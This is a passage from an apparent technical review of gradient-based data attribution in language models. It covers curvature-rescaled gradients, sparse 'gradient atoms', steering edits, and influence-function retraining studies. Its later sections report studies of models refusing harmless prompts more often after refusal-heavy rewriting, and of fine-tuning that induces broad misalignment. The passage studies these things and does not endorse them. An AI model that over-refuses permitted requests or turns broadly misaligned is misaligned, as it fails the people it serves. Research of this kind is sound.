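The second step corrects for curvature, which is how quickly the loss's slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. Directions with high curvature tend to dominate raw gradients. Suppose two examples have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the curvature is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The raw gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they look almost identical. Dividing each entry by the square root of its curvature gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. This rescales the axes so that a step of a given size affects the loss about equally in every direction.

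The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 trillion entries for 2.2 million weights. Rosser uses an approximation that requires less computation, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which handles one weight matrix at a time. On a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product δaᵀ, where a is the activation that enters the matrix and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.

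EK-FAC averages aaᵀ and δδᵀ over the training data, which gives two fairly small matrices. It then finds each matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Pairing every eigenvector of one with every eigenvector of the other gives a complete set of axes for the weight matrix. EK-FAC then measures λ, the average squared gradient along each axis, and uses it as the curvature. The older K-FAC method multiplies the two matrices' eigenvalues instead of measuring λ directly, which is why EK-FAC is called "eigenvalue-corrected".

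For each matrix m, the projected and rescaled gradient is

ĝᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ = Qₘᵀgᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ / √(λₘ + ε)

The columns of Qₘ are the chosen axes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. Rosser keeps the top 50 axes for each of 136 matrices and joins the results into a list of 6,800 numbers per example, which is 328 times shorter than the original gradient.

This compression could remove part of a gate. A gate links a particular activation (one that responds to missing text) to a particular push on the output, but EK-FAC chooses its axes as if a and δ varied independently. The full set of axes can still describe that link, but the method keeps only the 50 most sensitive, while the matrices average about 16,400 weights each. Iurada and colleagues froze the most sensitive weights to protect other tasks, and low-curvature editing uses a similar idea, so there is no particular reason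 to expect an edit along these axes to leave other behaviours unchanged.

### Four gradients and two atoms

The third step is sparse dictionary learning. It describes each gradient as a combination of a few atoms from a shared list:

ĝᵢ ≈ cᵢ₁d₁ + cᵢ₂d₂ + … + cᵢₖdₖ

Rosser first scales every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and sets K to 500. The usual procedure looks for atoms d and coefficients c that minimise

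Σᵢ [½‖ĝᵢ − Σⱼcᵢⱼdⱼ‖² + μΣⱼ|cᵢⱼ|]

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. μ sets the balance between the two.

Take four training examples with gradients in two dimensions:

| Training example | Gradient | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects one sentence | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects another sentence | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
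| Asks for a missing text to translate | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for a missing sentence to correct | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct all four gradients, and three of the gradients need only one atom each. The table leaves out the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes. A researcher might label d₁ "grammar" and d₂ "request". The fourth example uses both atoms, and a method that puts each example in exactly one group could not show this.

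Sparse dictionary learning does not require atoms to be orthogonal, and these two are not. A weight change along the "request" atom therefore also moves the model along the "grammar" atom. Sparse coefficients mean that each example can be described with few atoms, but this does not show that the atoms can change behaviour independently.

Coefficients can also be negative. If the assistant asks for the missing text in some examples and pretends to have it in others, one atom could describe both groups with opposite signs. Flipping the signs of an atom and all its coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so an atom's sign is arbitrary and a researcher has to try both.

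Rosser tested three values of μ. At 0.01, the median atom was active on about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples. At 0.1, it was active on about 100, and at 1.0 every coefficient was zero.

Arithmetic explains much of this. With only one atom, the coefficient is zero unless the atom's cosine similarity with the gradient exceeds μ in absolute value. No cosine exceeds 1, so μ = 1 had to set every coefficient to zero. Two random directions in 6,800 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012 in absolute value, so μ = 0.01 would let in roughly 2,000 examples by chance. The middle setting, 0.1, is far above chance and a sensible choice, but nobody knows how stable the atoms are as μ varies between 0.01 and 1, or with 200 or 1,000 atoms instead of 500.

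### What coherence measures

The fourth step scores each atom by how well its strongest examples agree. If S is the set of the top 20 examples for an atom, its coherence is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

coherence = [1 / (|S|(|S| − 1))] Σ cos(gₐ, g_b), summed over all a ≠ b in S

A low coherence score is compatible with a real shared direction. If each gradient is the sum of a common part and an independent part that varies between examples, a coherence of 0.111, the score of the atom that Rosser used to steer requests, means that the common part accounts for about 11% of each gradient's squared length. The average of 20 such gradients would have a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the common direction, because the independent parts mostly cancel. But the common direction does not capture the other 89% of each gradient's squared length, or whatever the model learns from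 that part.

The coherence score uses the raw gradients, to check that an atom isn't an artefact of the projection. High coherence may therefore partly reflect a shared high-curvature direction, which is the problem the rescaling was meant to solve. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) would score 0.98, although they are unrelated after rescaling.

### Back to a weight change

The fifth step turns an atom dⱼ into a weight change vⱼ with one number for each trainable weight, and the edited model has the weights θ ± αvⱼ. Rosser describes this as reversing the projection, which could mean either of two calculations. In the curvature example, undoing the division turns the atom (1, 1) into (10, 1), a typical gradient. But treating the atom as a step in the rescaled units gives the weight change (0.1, 1). These directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. The paper's mention of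 a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, suggests the second calculation.

Another complication comes from the adapter. It adds BA to a weight matrix, and the edit appears to change both B and A, since 34 layers with two adapted matrices each and two factors per matrix make 136 matrices in all. The edited adapter is then

(B + αv_B)(A + αv_A) = BA + α(v_BA + Bv_A) + α²v_Bv_A

Reversing the edit flips the sign of the linear term but not the quadratic term. Suppose the linear term raises the logit for a request by α and the quadratic term lowers it by 0.3α². At α = 1, the edit changes the logit by +0.7 and its reverse changes it by −1.3. At α = 5, the changes are −2.5 and −12.5, so both the edit and its reverse suppress the request.

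This could make a behaviour easier to suppress than to increase even if the atom itself favours neither. An easy test is to average the two edited products BA from opposite directions, which cancels the middle term, and apply the average as a separate edit. If requests fall just as much under that edit, the α² term is responsible, and the result provides little evidence about the direction v.

### The atoms in Gemma

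Rosser's 5,000 fine-tuning examples for Gemma-3 4B IT included arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, coding and creative writing. Computing the gradients took 170 seconds on eight data-centre GPUs, and the other steps took about 25 minutes on CPUs. Rosser then labelled the 50 most coherent atoms by reading each one's top 20 examples.

Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1, and five were above 0.5. The top five corresponded to short factual answers (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes/no answers (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). Grammar correction also appeared in two less coherent atoms, and programming in several. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms.

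Two atoms concern incomplete requests. Atom 52 has a coherence of 0.230 and is active on 57 examples. Its label in the table of atoms is "Please provide the input", a refusal on missing input. Atom 161 has a coherence of 0.111, is active on 47 examples, and is labelled "systematic refusal on unclear input". According to the main text, both capture the reply "Please provide the input". The steering test used only atom 161, although atom 52 has a higher coherence and a label closer to that reply.

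It is also unclear whether the two atoms represent two directions or one that the dictionary split. The existing gradients could help settle this through a figure Rosser doesn't report, the average cosine similarity between an example from one atom's group and an example from the other's. If the examples shared a single direction and were otherwise independent, this average would be about √(0.230 × 0.111), or 0.16. An average near zero would mean two separate directions, and removing one could then leave many requests in place.

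### Five steering tests

Rosser edited the model in both directions along five atoms, using five step sizes from 0.5 to 10. Each atom had its own 100 test prompts, again about 60 that invited the behaviour and 40 neutral ones. A pattern-matching program looked for signs of the behaviour, such as a code block or at least two bulleted lines.

| Atom | Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest after editing | Lowest after editing |
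|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 415 | Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| 64 | Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| 161 | Requests for clarification | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| 469 | Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| 299 | Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Three of the five behaviours fell to near zero, and numbered lists arguably did too, but code fell only from 42% to 28%. The paper's discussion is therefore inaccurate in stating that all five fell to near zero. Coherence was also a poor predictor of an edit's effect, since the largest change came from one of the two least coherent atoms.

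At a step size of 5, the edited model no longer asked for necessary things missing from a prompt and replied "Okay." instead. This reply doesn't indicate whether the model still registered the gap, unlike an invented sentence or "There is nothing here to correct". The model may also have replied this way because it had become very terse.

The edit could plausibly have removed requests by making the model terse, since that would remove most sentences. The opposite edit made the model wordier, and Rosser suggests that the atom captures a dimension from terse to verbose. A quick check would be to count the words in the model's responses to grammar prompts that include the sentence to correct. If the model still corrects the sentence normally, it has probably lost something specific to requests, but not if it answers "Okay." to everything.

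The published results don't include random weight changes of the same size, which would be another useful control. At the largest step sizes, the yes/no edit left the model incoherent, so some of the drops could be due to general damage.

### What the 50% baseline hides

The 50% baseline for requests combines inviting and neutral prompts, so it fits a sharp gate and a loose one equally well. If the split is exactly 60 and 40, it even fits a model with no gate at all, as the last row shows:

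| Model | Requests on 60 inviting prompts | Requests on 40 neutral prompts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gate | 50 | 0 | 83% | 0% |
| Loose gate | 40 | 10 | 67% | 25% |
| No gate | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

A pooled rate of 0% means both counts are zero, but what the edit achieved depends on the baseline. If the baseline was the loose gate, a fifth of the drop came from removing false alarms, which most people would consider an improvement. If the baseline had no gate, the edit removed a tendency to ask, and the result provides no evidence about a condition.

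Smaller edits would be more informative. Suppose an edit to the sharp-gate model lowers the pooled rate to 25%. If the model makes 25 requests on inviting prompts and none on neutral ones, the gate still works but the response is weaker. If it makes 15 on inviting prompts and 10 on neutral ones, it asks at the same rate on both, so the gate is gone but the response remains. Rosser tried step sizes of 0.5, 1 and 2 as well as 5, so counting the replies at those smaller steps separately for inviting and neutral prompts would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

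The rise of only 5 points in the other direction is also hard to interpret. With 60 inviting prompts, a perfect gate scores 60%, so a model that starts with 50 hits and no false alarms can gain at most 10 points without making mistakes. A gain of 5 would be half of that, but the standard error of a 50% rate on 100 prompts is about 5 points, and this was the best of ten edits, so the true gain may be zero. Rosser concludes that behaviours seem easier to suppress than to amplify, but in this test the request rate could fall by 50 points and had very little room to rise without false alarms.

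In the pooled results for bulleted lists, 94 of 100 replies contained bullets, but only 60 prompts invited them. At least 34 of the 40 neutral prompts must therefore have received bullets too, a false-alarm rate of at least 85%. The most successful steering result turned a conditional behaviour into one that the model shows nearly all the time. The bullet atom apparently changes the response, and either contains no gate or pushes hard enough to override it.

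### Does an atom encode the reply or the condition?

The examples behind atom 52 have prompts that lack something and replies that ask for it in similar words. Either similarity could make their gradients point the same way.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated what a task is about from the form of its answer. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, maths, science and code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats, producing 35 datasets. Two formats were binary judgements, four were multiple choice with different option labels, and one was a structured data format. Two datasets could therefore share a task but differ in format, or vice versa.

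For each pair of datasets A and B, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients from A and gradients from B. To correct for noise, they divided this average by √(c_A × c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within each dataset. If c_A and c_B are both 0.1 and the average across the datasets is 0.04, the corrected value is 0.4.

Pairs with the same format but different tasks had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. For pairs with the same questions but different classes of format, it was close to zero, hardly different from pairs with nothing in common. This ordering held in eight models from four families, and at checkpoints from early pre-training through instruction tuning. Kim and colleagues used only question-answering benchmarks and a small set of formats, so the result may not extend to every kind of reply.

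The form of the gradient may help explain this. For gradients on single tokens,

cos(δ₁a₁ᵀ, δ₂a₂ᵀ) = cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

The vector δ depends heavily on which token the model should write next, while a depends heavily on what the model has processed so far. Activations usually share a large common component, so cos(a₁, a₂) is often high even for different prompts. Suppose it is 0.8 for a stripped grammar prompt and a stripped translation prompt. If both replies start with "Please" and their δ vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the gradients have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a stripped grammar prompt and its complete twin, cos(a₁, a₂) might be 0.9, but the replies start differently. If their δ vectors have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A clustering method would separate the stripped prompt from its twin because their replies differ, even if the missing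 text barely changed the activations.

Rosser interprets the atoms as task types rather than topics, but the most coherent ones also have distinctive answer formats: one word, yes or no, a number, or a category label. Task and format go together in the fine-tuning data, so we can't tell from the atoms which one produced the grouping. Format more likely explains at least the coherence scores, because they are computed from raw gradients, which Kim and colleagues also used. The rescaled gradients used for the dictionary might behave differently.

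Two earlier studies that Rosser cites in support of gradient grouping leave the same question open. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) wanted a model to try several approaches to a maths problem instead of repeating one. They clustered training gradients, then trained either one model with a prefix for each cluster or a separate model for each. Rosser cites their 98.7% score as evidence that clustering recovers functional groups, but the score measures how well the clusters matched the AI model, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B, that wrote each solution. The two models surely differ in how they reason, but they also differ in layout and common phrases, and the score doesn't show which of these differences the clusters reflect. Training with the clusters still produced gains of up to 10% on a general maths dataset that had no labels for the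 approach.

In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) briefly trained an adapter, then clustered the gradients of 12,000 examples from finance, creative writing, coding and maths. They used singular value decomposition to find the gradients' main directions of variation and k-means to assign each example to one of seven clusters. They then trained a separate adapter for each cluster and a small network to choose between adapters. With Llama-2 7B, this method reached 59.1% accuracy on the mixed data, compared with 48.1% for a single adapter, 53.3% for clusters based on the examples' text, and 38.3% for random clusters.

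The comparison with random clusters shows that the gradients carry useful information about which examples to train together. The clusters crossed subject boundaries, and one mixed finance and code. But they also differed markedly in form, with one full of mathematical typesetting commands and another full of programming keywords. The network that chose adapters took only the prompt text as input and was 99.4% accurate, so whatever distinguished these clusters was mostly visible in the prompt.

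Seven clusters would also be too few to isolate a rare behaviour. Atoms 52 and 161 are together active on at most about 2% of Rosser's examples. A coarse clustering would probably merge those examples with other short replies.

The format experiment suggests a direct test for the missing-input atoms. A researcher could take stripped and complete grammar prompts and pair each with both replies, the request and the correction. Some of these pairs would be wrong answers, such as a request for a sentence that is already there, but it is possible to compute a gradient for any pair. A small weight change αv changes the log-probability of reply y on prompt x by about

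αv · ∇ln p(y|x)

If a step along the atom raises the request's log-probability on the stripped prompt but barely changes it on the complete prompt, the weight change has a conditional effect. If the step raises it equally on both prompts, the condition comes from the model's existing weights, as it can with a graft.

### Directions with a known answer

Nobody knows the true list of behaviours in Gemma, so the atoms can't be checked against one. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tested a similar idea on small networks whose parts they did know. Their method also breaks gradients into a few shared directions, but it doesn't use training answers. For each input, it computes how the weights would need to change to move the output closer to, or further from, the output for another input chosen at random.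 It therefore describes what a finished model can do, whether or not a particular dataset taught it.

One network had to copy five input features through a hidden layer with only two units, so the features overlapped. The method recovered five directions, one for each feature. Chrisman and colleagues then moved the weights along each direction and measured the change in output on 1,000 inputs. Each edit mainly affected inputs with the matching feature and had a small effect on features that overlapped with it in the hidden layer. A deeper network that squared each of its inputs gave similar results, although large edits also affected the other outputs.

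A claim of separability requires this kind of test because it measures how an edit affects other behaviours. Rosser measured each atom only on its own behaviour. We know that atom 161 can remove requests, but not what it does to yes/no answers, code or lists. Test prompts for all five behaviours already exist, so every edit could be tested on every set, for a total of 25 combinations. If atom 161 also eliminated lists, for instance, it would be hard to argue that it was a direction for requests.

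Success in small networks doesn't guarantee success in a language model. Chrisman and colleagues designed their networks so that only a few computations were active on any input, whereas the two versions of the grammar prompt share almost everything. When they applied the method to one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, the 100 directions they found left about 40% of the gradient unexplained. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that mattered most where "Thank" should be followed by "you", but they didn't test whether changing one affected the model's other behaviour. Rosser doesn't report how much of the gradients the 500 atoms leave unexplained.

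Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, also checked their directions against a known answer, but in image-generating models. For pairs of images generated from the same prompt, they computed gradients that show how the numerical representation of a word in the prompt would have to change to turn one image into the other. They then broke the gradients from thousands of pairs into directions, such as one that makes a generated elf look more like a Christmas helper.

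The method recovered between 94% and 97% of the true space of variation on artificial images of simple shapes, where the attributes that could vary were known. Precision was about as high for squares and triangles but only 73% for circles, so over a quarter of the space recovered for circles was spurious.

Rosser calls this the closest relative of Gradient Atoms, but Skierś and colleagues change the representation of a word rather than the model's weights. They also keep the prompt fixed and study the variety of outputs it allows, so no condition changes. To find a gate the same way, a researcher would have to vary the prompt while holding the reply fixed, for example by comparing the gradients for one request with a stripped prompt and with the complete version. Subtracting one gradient from the other would remove much of the reply's contribution to both and leave more of what depends on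 the missing text.

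## Tracing the behaviour to training examples and retraining without them

Gradient atoms sort training examples into groups, but they don't show whether a model would behave differently without one of those groups. To find out, a researcher has to change the examples, retrain the model and count the replies that show the behaviour. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so researchers usually rank the examples first with an influence function, which estimates how the trained model would change if one example had slightly more or less weight in training.

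### From one example's weight to a change in behaviour

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ)

Now give one example, zᵢ, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(zᵢ, θ) instead. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the new weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

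H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ)

where H is the curvature matrix of J. The last step is to choose a number f(θ) that measures the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a request on stripped prompts. By the chain rule, the influence of zᵢ on f is

df/dε = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ)

If an example has a positive influence, giving it more weight should raise f. Deleting the example removes its weight of 1/N, so the predicted change in f is −1/N times its influence.

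In a small example, a model has one weight, the logit for requesting missing text, and is trained on ten examples where the text is missing. Seven outputs request the text and three invent a result, so the fitted model requests it with probability 0.7. The loss has slope −0.3 on each request and 0.7 on each invented result, and the curvature is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With f equal to the logit, each request has an influence of 0.3/0.21, or 1.43, and each invented result has an influence of −0.7/0.21, or −3.33. Deleting one request should lower the logit by 0.14, and retraining without it would lower the logit by 0.15. Deleting one invented result should raise the logit by 0.33, and retraining without it would raise the logit by 0.41.

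### Where the assumptions fail

Large models don't meet most of the conditions in this derivation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that training rarely reaches a true minimum, and that the curvature is often zero or negative in some directions, which makes H⁻¹ undefined or misleading. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists, but the formula then estimates something slightly different. Removing one example can also have a smaller effect than the random differences between two training runs.

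Another obstacle is that H is too large to compute explicitly for a language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used approximations such as EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights.

Summing the estimates for individual examples also doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting a group. In the ten-example model, the predicted effects of deleting the seven requests sum to −1.0, which would lower the probability of a request from 70% to 46%. But deleting all seven would leave no requests in the data, so the probability would fall to zero.

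Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The model stayed safe when trained on the ordinary instructions alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible for its harmful replies. How well influence methods found those examples depended on their share of the data. When they made up half of it, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first for over 90% of test replies, but when they made up 8%, the best method did so for only 7%. Comparing activations worked almost every time. Li and colleagues also suggest a deeper problem, that a large change in the weights need not produce a large change in behaviour.

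Sindlinger and colleagues used a stricter check on small models trained from scratch. They trained one model with every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, and another without those sentences. After confirming that the ability came from those sentences, they tested whether influence functions could find them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. A ranking for missing-input requests might likewise include many examples that don't ask for anything.

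### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

The most informative retraining experiment for this subject targets abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights on the same 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data. They measured abstention with 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or a false premise. Another model wrote a short abstaining reply to each question, and f was the average log-probability of those replies.

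For each model, the researchers ranked the training examples by influence and selected the top and bottom 1,600 (2.5% each). The top examples should encourage abstention and the bottom ones should discourage it. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses to either abstain or agree to comply. Each version started from the same base model and was trained on the data in the same order. Random sets of the same size served as controls.

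Deleting or doubling training examples had weak, unstable effects that didn't reliably exceed those of the random controls and were sometimes in the wrong direction. Giving the examples other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The table gives the hit rate for abstention on AbstentionBench questions after rewriting responses so that they abstain.

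| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting top-ranked examples often produced a large early rise that faded as training continued, while the effect of rewriting bottom-ranked examples tended to grow. Gemma was an exception, as its final column shows. Rewriting responses so that they complied lowered abstention, again by more than the same change to random examples.

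The higher hit rates came with more false alarms. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 45% of the test questions were unanswerable. On that basis, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised OLMo2-7B's false-alarm rate from about 11% to about 25%, while its accuracy went from 70.1% to 70.0%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for questions about financial tables, the distance between answerable and unanswerable questions was about 1.1 standard deviations before the rewriting and 1.0 after it. The rewriting therefore made the model more likely to abstain without improving its ability to tell which questions were unanswerable.

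In each of the other three models, too, the rewriting that most raised the hit rate slightly lowered accuracy. Luo and colleagues emphasise that F1, an average of precision and recall, improved over random rewriting. But F1 can rise simply because a model that abstains too rarely starts abstaining more often.

### Why rewriting does more than deleting

Rewriting an example has a larger effect than deleting it, partly because rewriting both removes the example's original influence on the weights and adds one in the opposite direction. In the ten-example model, deleting an invented result raises the request logit by 0.41, and doubling the weight of a request raises it by 0.13. Rewriting an invented result as a request raises it by 0.54, the sum of the two.

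The difference between deleting an example and replacing its response is much larger when the model already fits the original response. Suppose the model makes a request on some prompt with probability 0.02, and the training output is an ordinary answer. That example pushes the request's logit down with a slope of only 0.02, so deleting it changes almost nothing. Replacing the output with a request pushes the logit up with a slope of 0.98. Luo and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they held the model fixed and recomputed influence scores with the new responses. The scores moved strongly towards abstention, and those of the bottom-ranked examples changed sign.

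This would apply to random examples too, so it doesn't explain why the ranking helped. The prompts matter here because examples from both ends of the ranking were closer than average to unanswerable questions, judging by a direction in the model's activations. One bottom-ranked prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the original response compared them confidently. An abstaining response to that prompt teaches the model something it can generalise, whereas one to a random coding request mostly conflicts with thousands of similar examples that have ordinary answers.

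Ranking by the size of the influence, ignoring its sign, worked about as well for abstaining rewrites on OLMo2-1B. So the ranking seems to find relevant prompts well, whether or not it correctly predicts the effect of their original responses. Abstaining rewrites had much less effect when applied to the prompts closest to the unanswerable direction, probably because many of the original responses already abstained.

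The rewriting results therefore show which examples are good ones to rewrite to teach abstention, but not where the model learned the abstention it already had. Deletion tests this more directly, and deleting 2.5% of the data revealed no small set of examples that the behaviour clearly depended on. The same distinction matters for a model that asks for missing input. If a researcher rewrote 100 of the training responses that ask for it so that they invented results instead, and the model stopped asking, the new responses might have taught it to invent results. The model might have kept asking if the researcher had only deleted the 100 examples.

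The rewritten responses were also crude. Those that agreed to comply came from 20 templates, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request", which agrees to the request without answering it. Some of the fall in abstention may just reflect models learning to write sentences like that.

### Which behaviours moved, and in which models

Rewriting mostly affected the kinds of question used to compute the influence scores. Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or a false premise, and much less on subjective questions and questions with underspecified context. Underspecified context is the category closest to a missing input, and there rewriting the selected examples often had a weaker effect than rewriting random ones. If a single gate controlled every kind of abstention, abstention should have risen in all the categories together. The uneven rise is modest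 evidence for separate gates, or at least for separate training examples behind them. It also suggests that a ranking computed for abstention may not find the examples behind missing-input requests.

General ability suffered little. On OLMo2-1B, the grade-school maths score fell from 38.7% to between 36% and 37%, but rewriting random examples lowered it about as much. The effect of rewriting grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200. Deletion and doubling showed no such trend, so their weak result at 1,600 wasn't due to that particular number.

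Related models produced fairly similar rankings of which examples mattered. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Gemma's bottom-ranked set overlapped with the other models' top-ranked sets by 12% to 15%, which may be connected with its unusual results. Examples chosen with OLMo2-1B still generally worked better than random ones in the other three models.

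Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting top-ranked examples as refusals raised the safety score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.80. But the score on XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting examples to comply instead lowered the safety score to 0.33 with top-ranked examples and 0.35 with random ones, so the ranking made almost no difference to that score.

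### Attributing changes to a policy over features

An influence score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether an example that encourages refusal changes what the model detects in a prompt or how it responds to what it detects. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to separate these two effects. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, much as gradient atoms are used to represent gradients. From one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts.

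They then fitted a linear policy that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those features:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X lists the features of one test prompt, Y holds the log-probabilities, and λ keeps the coefficients W from growing too large. To measure a training pair's effect, they took one gradient step on it and recorded the changes ΔX and ΔY. A first-order approximation converts these into a change in W with two parts, one for each pathway.

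With one prompt, one feature and λ = 0, the coefficient is y/x, the log-probability divided by the feature's value. If the feature's value is 2 and the log-probability is −20, the coefficient is −10. If training raises the log-probability to −16, the coefficient becomes −8. If training instead raises the feature to 2.5 and leaves the log-probability unchanged, the coefficient also becomes −8, although the model is no more likely to refuse. The coefficient can therefore change without any change in behaviour, so it is essential to keep the pathways apart.

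Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many pairs affected features that had little to do with their content. For instance, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog also shifted the coefficient for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The researchers reviewed the flagged pairs by hand, removed those that seemed to teach the wrong thing, and retrained the model. Accuracy on 200 test prompts rose by 4.5 points, from 79.5% to 84.0%. Removing pairs by an automatic rule raised accuracy by only 0.5 points.

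The model trained on all 200 pairs refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts and 38 of 100 harmless ones. After the manual removal, it refused 96 harmful prompts and 28 harmless ones. The original model had refused 74 harmful prompts and 4 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 85.0%, so most of the false alarms introduced by fine-tuning remained. The experiment had one training run and no control that removed the same number of random pairs. Removing pairs also changed the balance between refusals and answers, so training on fewer refusals might have done as well.

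The policy is a weak description of the model. On the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, scoring 63.9% against 50%. In most of the fits, the feature with the largest positive coefficient was associated with fewer refusals, apparently because that coefficient corrected for others. A training example's effect on the policy may therefore differ considerably from its effect on the model. A similar policy for missing-input requests would first have to predict those requests well from the features, including on matched pairs of stripped and complete prompts.

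### Misalignment, where filtering changed the outcome

Influence-based filtering has worked better on emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. These effects are small, but each result is an average over 12 training runs.

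Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into tenths by influence, trained a model on each, and found that the ranking was informative throughout its range. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential gave a rate about 20 points lower. Yet even low-influence examples caused misalignment, and training on a random 5% of the data caused as much as training on the full dataset. Rankings from other models worked less well than OLMo's own, and for some datasets two models' rankings were negatively correlated.

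In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) change f, the quantity that the influence function measures, from the probability of particular replies to v · a(x). Here v is a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil", and v · a(x) is the component of the activation a(x) along that direction. This should make the method less likely to select training examples that merely share words with a test reply. They tested it on four datasets, each an equal mix of harmless examples and examples of bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or mistaken maths. On all four, filtering by concept influence changed the retrained models' "evil" scores more effectively than filtering by ordinary influence functions.

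Another method skips the gradients and ranks examples by how far their activations point along v. It was about 20 times faster and often competitive, but it sometimes failed on the maths mistakes, which look nothing like the trait they produce. But it gave the best result on a real dataset of conversations. Training on the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, 67, and reduced the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8.

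For the missing-input case, v could be the average difference in activations between prompts with the input removed and complete prompts. The ranking would then favour examples that strengthen the model's response to the missing input, rather than examples that contain the word "please".

### Why abstention and misalignment gave different results

The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a dataset made entirely of bad advice and saw a fall of about 5 points, while Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of a broad mixture. An effect proportional to the amount of data removed would be hard to detect in the second case without many repeated runs. The behaviour also persisted after filtering in both cases, since a misalignment rate of 40% is still very high.

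OLMo gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it saw the bad advice, so the advice clearly caused the misalignment. By contrast, a model may already be able to abstain before fine-tuning, and ordinary examples of any kind could then bring out that behaviour by making the model act as an assistant.

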